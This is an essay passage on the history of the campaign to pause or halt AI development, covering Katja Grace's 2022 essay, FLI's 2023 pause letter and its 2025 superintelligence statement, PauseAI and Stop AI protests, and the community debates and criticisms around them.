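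The Center for AI Safety's statement is closest to Carl Shulman's advice in a comment on Grace's essay, which was to get experts and officials to accept the danger before demanding sacrifices. The statement made no demands, so the heads of three leading companies could sign it and go on training larger models.

### How FLI came to write its letter

Tallinn described the letter's origins a few weeks after it appeared, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. FLI's leaders held a regular call on 21 March. They had noticed that prominent people were starting to voice alarm, including the journalist Ezra Klein, who compared AI development to summoning minds, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. People were also worried about the race in private, including some who worked at AI companies. FLI thought it could show these people how many others agreed with them. Its earlier open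 letters had attracted about a thousand signatures at most, but tens of thousands of people tried to sign this one within days, and the website struggled.

The drafters put the six-month figure into the letter, took it out and put it back. Tallinn said the winning argument was about what would happen if the campaign failed. If companies refused an indefinite pause, people could say the companies would have accepted a short one, so a refusal to stop for even six months would be more revealing. A successful short pause would also show that pausing was possible, as Grace mentioned in an interview that spring. The blog post *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* gives another reason, that China could not plausibly overtake the United States in six months.

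Tallinn acknowledged to the same podcast that he wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one. He had told The Cognitive Revolution that training each new generation of model carried a 1–50% risk of destroying the planet. Someone who believes that would see a six-month pause as only a start. He was also an investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board, and had earlier been a director of DeepMind. He had invested in such companies to gain some influence over them, and he was now publicly asking them to stop. Both the companies and the campaign to pause them came from the social world that Scott Alexander compared to a club of oil executives and environmentalists.

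Tegmark gave a similar explanation six months later, as Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said that GPT-4 had arrived much sooner than experts expected, and that people were full of "pent up anxiety" but afraid of being called Luddites if they expressed it. He wanted to make the conversation respectable and had never expected an immediate pause.

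In its haste, FLI did not check names at first, and somebody added Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who rejects the danger and had not signed. Zvi noted in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that FLI had to suspend the list while it dealt with false signatures. The outreach to people with other grievances also went badly. FLI had cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models, but three of its four authors criticised the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told reporters that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. This supports Shulman's warning that campaigners with different fears would not readily adopt limits on large models as their cause.

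### Did the forum debate lead to the letters?

Grace thanked two FLI founders, Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, in the long list of acknowledgements at the end of her essay. Oliver Habryka later recalled reading a draft around the middle of 2022, so people in this circle were discussing her arguments well before she published them. Since then, FLI had also moved from calling for debate about AI to calling for a halt by March.

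Tallinn and Tegmark also used the phrase "suicide race", which Grace had given as a name to the second of her invented games. The write-up of Tallinn's appearance on the London podcast says he used it for the competition between companies. Under Madhav's summary of a podcast interview with Tegmark, an EA Forum commenter praised Tegmark's line that AI is a suicide race, not an arms race, a contrast Grace had already drawn. Tallinn and Tegmark may well have got the phrase from her, but she could have picked it up from one of the people she had been talking to about the subject for months, and it is an obvious phrase for anyone who thinks the winner will die.

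FLI's founders did not credit Grace in their accounts of how the letter began. Tallinn listed newspaper essays, private conversations and the state of the race, while Tegmark talked about GPT-4. When Tallinn explained the letter's purpose, the only forum writer he mentioned was Alexander, who had recently complained that OpenAI promised to be careful in the future without saying when. FLI asked the same question in its letter. So Alexander was closer to the letter's central complaint than Grace was, even though he had written the best-known explanation of why the community did not fight AI companies.

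In the letter's footnotes, FLI cited 12 works to show that AI is dangerous, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a report by Joe Carlsmith and papers by other researchers in the AI safety community. It cited none of the 2022 posts about slowing AI. The community clearly supplied many of the reasons for fearing AI, but there is much less evidence that the forum debate supplied the arguments for a pause.

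When Hear This Idea interviewed Grace that spring, the host said her essay had "preempted" the letter. It had come first, but Grace did not claim credit. She had signed the letter because she thought even a failed campaign would help the next one if it attracted enough attention. She worried most that a pause might erase the leading company's lead and make the race faster afterwards. She accepted that if the only choice were between a six-month pause and none, it might be better to leave one company ahead in the hope that it would stop near the end. But she thought both outcomes were pretty bad, and that a short pause made a long one more likely.

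In his later review of her essay, Habryka found it hard to tell how influential it had been, but his best guess was "very". He said that he and many others had changed their strategies around the time she published it, and that slowing AI became a much more common goal. Another reviewer also thought the essay had been quite influential, and a later writer on the EA Forum called it seminal and traced the start of the idea's popularity to its publication. Consistent with this account, MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

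Habryka's timing doesn't distinguish the essay's effect from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. The posts listed on LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* topic page provide a rough check.

| Period | Listed posts |
| --- | --- |
| January 2022 until Grace's essay | 3 |
| The five days after her essay | 6 |
| The next three months | 1 |
| The 19 days after FLI's letter became public | 9 |

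The six posts that followed her essay scored between −2 and 33 points, and most belonged to two series that were probably already in preparation. The posts that followed the letter were more widely read. One of them, *AI Summer Harvest*, took its name from the letter's closing image of a long "AI summer", so the forum was also taking ideas from the public campaign. The list is incomplete because users choose which posts to tag, and it omits several from 2022. But the posts on it do not suggest that writing on the subject grew steadily from Grace's essay to the letter.

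I think Grace's essay mattered most inside the community. It gave people who were already uneasy a respectable argument for working on a slowdown, and probably made some of them readier to support the letter. FLI would probably have written something similar without her, because its founders had feared AI for more than a decade and, after GPT-4, more people were willing to listen. Yudkowsky's article came out when it did because of the letter, and the May statement was designed for company leaders whom Grace's argument had not persuaded to stop.

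### PauseAI and public protest

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He began worrying about AI after reading *Superintelligence*, and he put his job on hold to run the group. Members held their first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In October they demonstrated in several countries on the same day, and in May 2024 they demonstrated in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit.

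PauseAI's main demand is a treaty, enforced by an international agency, that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The demand combines the letter's focus on the largest models with Yudkowsky's refusal to set an end date, but leaves out his proposal for air strikes. The group also requires its protesters to obey the law. Some activists wanted to go further and formed Stop AI, which blocks the entrances to OpenAI's offices and wants a permanent ban on AGI.

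Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, became the best-known advocate of public campaigning within effective altruism and went on to lead PauseAI's American organisation. In September 2023 she argued that the AI safety community had relied almost entirely on an "inside game", in which experts advise companies and officials, and had neglected the "outside game" of public pressure. She thought the two help each other, because advisers have more influence when voters are also demanding action. She considered a pause a good demand partly because anyone can understand it and because it makes developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe.

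Elmore's argument challenges Alexander's case for the alliance with AI companies. He had worried that the community would lose its friends in industry if it campaigned. Her argument implies that those friends could get more done if there were also protesters, and that different people can do the protesting and the advising. This depends on companies treating protesters and advisers as separate groups, which is easier if the advisers do not join the protests but harder if both groups are widely known to belong to the same movement.

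LessWrong readers never showed as much enthusiasm for protest as they had for the idea of slowing AI. The scores below are from spring 2025.

| LessWrong post | Date | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lc on getting researchers to stop | April 2022 | 679 |
| Grace's essay | December 2022 | 551 |
| Copy of Yudkowsky's article | April 2023 | 268 |
| A post on PauseAI's international protest | October 2023 | 32 |
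| An explanation of why Stop AI was barricading OpenAI | October 2024 | −16 |

Fame and good writing affect these scores, so they don't directly measure support for protest. Still, a gap this large suggests that many people who upvoted Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" were willing to think about it but did not go on to support protest.

### The September 2023 debate

In September 2023 the EA Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI. Its organisers recruited eleven people to take part as individuals, including Elmore, Nora Belrose, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Thomas Larsen and an anonymous researcher from a major AI company. Belrose feared that a pause would end in a sudden leap. Larsen had helped to write the 2022 posts on buying time and now worked at the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the American government.

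Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI warned that an indefinite pause might last far too long, and that enforcing it everywhere could require something like a world government. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, argued that AI already tends to concentrate power and that restrictions could concentrate it further. Both were objecting to a policy that might be adopted, whereas in 2022 Grace had complained that people dismissed the subject before comparing policies.

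In October, Alexander summarized the debate by sorting community members' proposals for stopping AI companies. Fourteen months earlier, he had explained why the community did not oppose those companies. He distinguished a simple pause, like the one in FLI's letter, from a "surgical" pause, which would begin when advanced systems were most useful for alignment research and would use up the leading company's lead. Others wanted a complete stop, a pause until developers met a regulator's conditions, or no pause at all.

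The same disagreement continued that autumn over company safety policies. Anthropic had just published a conditional promise to pause training. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called such policies "pauses done right". He thought campaigners who demanded an immediate pause had not explained what should end it, whereas a company policy could state in advance when to stop and what would make it safe to resume. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed a large share of the community's funding, wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him. He was much less sure about a partial pause, and wanted people to support conditional commitments without presenting them as a substitute for regulation.

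Pause campaigners objected that the companies were setting their own conditions and could change them. They were right to worry, since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did in February 2026. But Hubinger had identified a gap in the six-month proposal. FLI's letter called for rules that would make AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but barely addressed what should happen if nobody could write them in time.

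Campaigners also found conditional promises useful. In August 2025 PauseAI's British group published a letter in which 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. The company had not published a full account of its safety tests when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The promise had not made Google pause, but it gave the politicians a specific complaint, which a general demand to stop would not have done.

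### Habryka's reservations

Habryka praised Grace's essay in his review but disliked what followed. When he first read her draft, he had been very hesitant about its central strategy. After watching people around him try to slow AI, he thought he had been hesitant for an important reason. He found their work "much more rhetorical" than he had hoped and thought it often violated principles he cared about deeply. His main example was the reliance on arguments about jobs and copyright that would also condemn much other technology. He was unsure how far the community could slow AI without giving up too much of its ability to think clearly. He also worried that it was too late to discuss that tradeoff sanely, because the subject had entered public politics.

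FLI's letter partly supports him. It mentions propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control, which worried FLI's founders most. It calls for a pause of at least six months, although Tallinn wanted a much longer one, and the organisers chose six months partly for tactical reasons. The words "at least" meant the request wasn't false, but it could easily have misled readers about what the organisers believed.

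LessWrong users had argued about the same problem when the letter appeared. One would have signed a narrower letter but refused to sign this one, because they did not think any rules could make advanced AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. They asked how someone who had signed could object if companies later adopted rules and declared their systems safe. Others pointed out that the letter called for a pause of at least six months, and the user admitted misreading that part. After thinking it over, the user still declined to sign, mainly because they distrusted the governments that the letter invited to step in. Another user replied that coordination is hard and time may be short, so people should support any effort close to what they believe.

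That reply is reasonable for a single signature, since nobody expects thousands of people to agree with every line, but it is less reassuring as a policy for a whole movement. Campaigners who accept one convenient exaggeration after another can end up far from what they believe, as Habryka had warned in 2022. An August 2023 LessWrong post argued that pause advocacy might do more harm than good, especially if campaigners failed to explain the risk to human survival.

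The advocates' best answer is that silence had also misled people. Tegmark thought fear of ridicule had kept researchers from saying what they believed, so a public letter made the discussion more honest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason for the May statement, telling a reporter that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). Grace told Hear This Idea that if the outcome you want is very far from what will happen by default, it is usually better to ask for something close to what you want. Small requests that already sound acceptable may never change what people consider possible. Her advice is about effectiveness, but following it would also narrow the gap between what campaigners ask for and what they want.

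Yudkowsky took that advice further than anyone. He wrote in an addendum that law ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose a treaty should be honest about the possible consequences of enforcing it. He stated his fear of extinction openly instead of hiding it behind worries about jobs. But many people heard a call for nuclear war, and his frankness gave opponents an easy way to dismiss the whole subject. So honest campaigning did harm too, but mostly to the campaign's reputation rather than to the community's ability to reason, which Habryka most wanted to protect.

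### From a pause to a prohibition

By autumn 2025, several people from the original debate had become full-time campaigners. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing for an international halt. That month Michaël Trazzi, who had interviewed Grace in 2022 about her disagreement with Alexander, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He stopped on medical advice after seven days, but another campaigner, Denys Sheremet, continued longer. They wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors did the same. Four months later, at Davos, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause on those terms. Nobody has shown that the hunger strike influenced his answer, and he had expressed sympathy for an eventual pause years earlier.

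FLI launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, although its website gives the date as 22 September. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign it.

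| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Who would be affected at once | A few leading companies | Nobody, unless a current project counts as developing superintelligence |
| Signatures on FLI's website in 2026 | 31,810 | 134,015 |

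The later statement has more than four times as many signatures as the letter, and it fixes two faults that critics found in the letter. It sets conditions instead of an arbitrary period, and it doesn't depend on experts writing adequate safety rules in six months. But its target is much vaguer. In 2023, anyone could tell which companies were preparing to train a model larger than GPT-4. Now a company can say that its next model is only slightly better than the last one and falls well short of superintelligence. Nobody knows which improvement will be fatal, as a commenter had pointed out under Grace's essay.

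FLI's campaign also broadened. In March 2026 it published a *Pro-Human AI Declaration* from a large coalition. The declaration opposes replacing people with AI and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, and calls for AI that strengthens communities and protects dignity and liberty. These aims can attract people who have never worried about extinction, so the coalition is the kind of alliance Habryka had mixed feelings about.

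The groups that came out of the debate still disagree about what should stop. PauseAI wants a treaty to halt the most powerful training runs, while Stop AI wants nobody ever to build AGI. MIRI's researchers favour an international agreement led by the United States and China. FLI has the most signatures and has left the choice of method to governments. None has won a binding pause, and the only halts at a leading company in 2026 were two short ones OpenAI imposed on itself.
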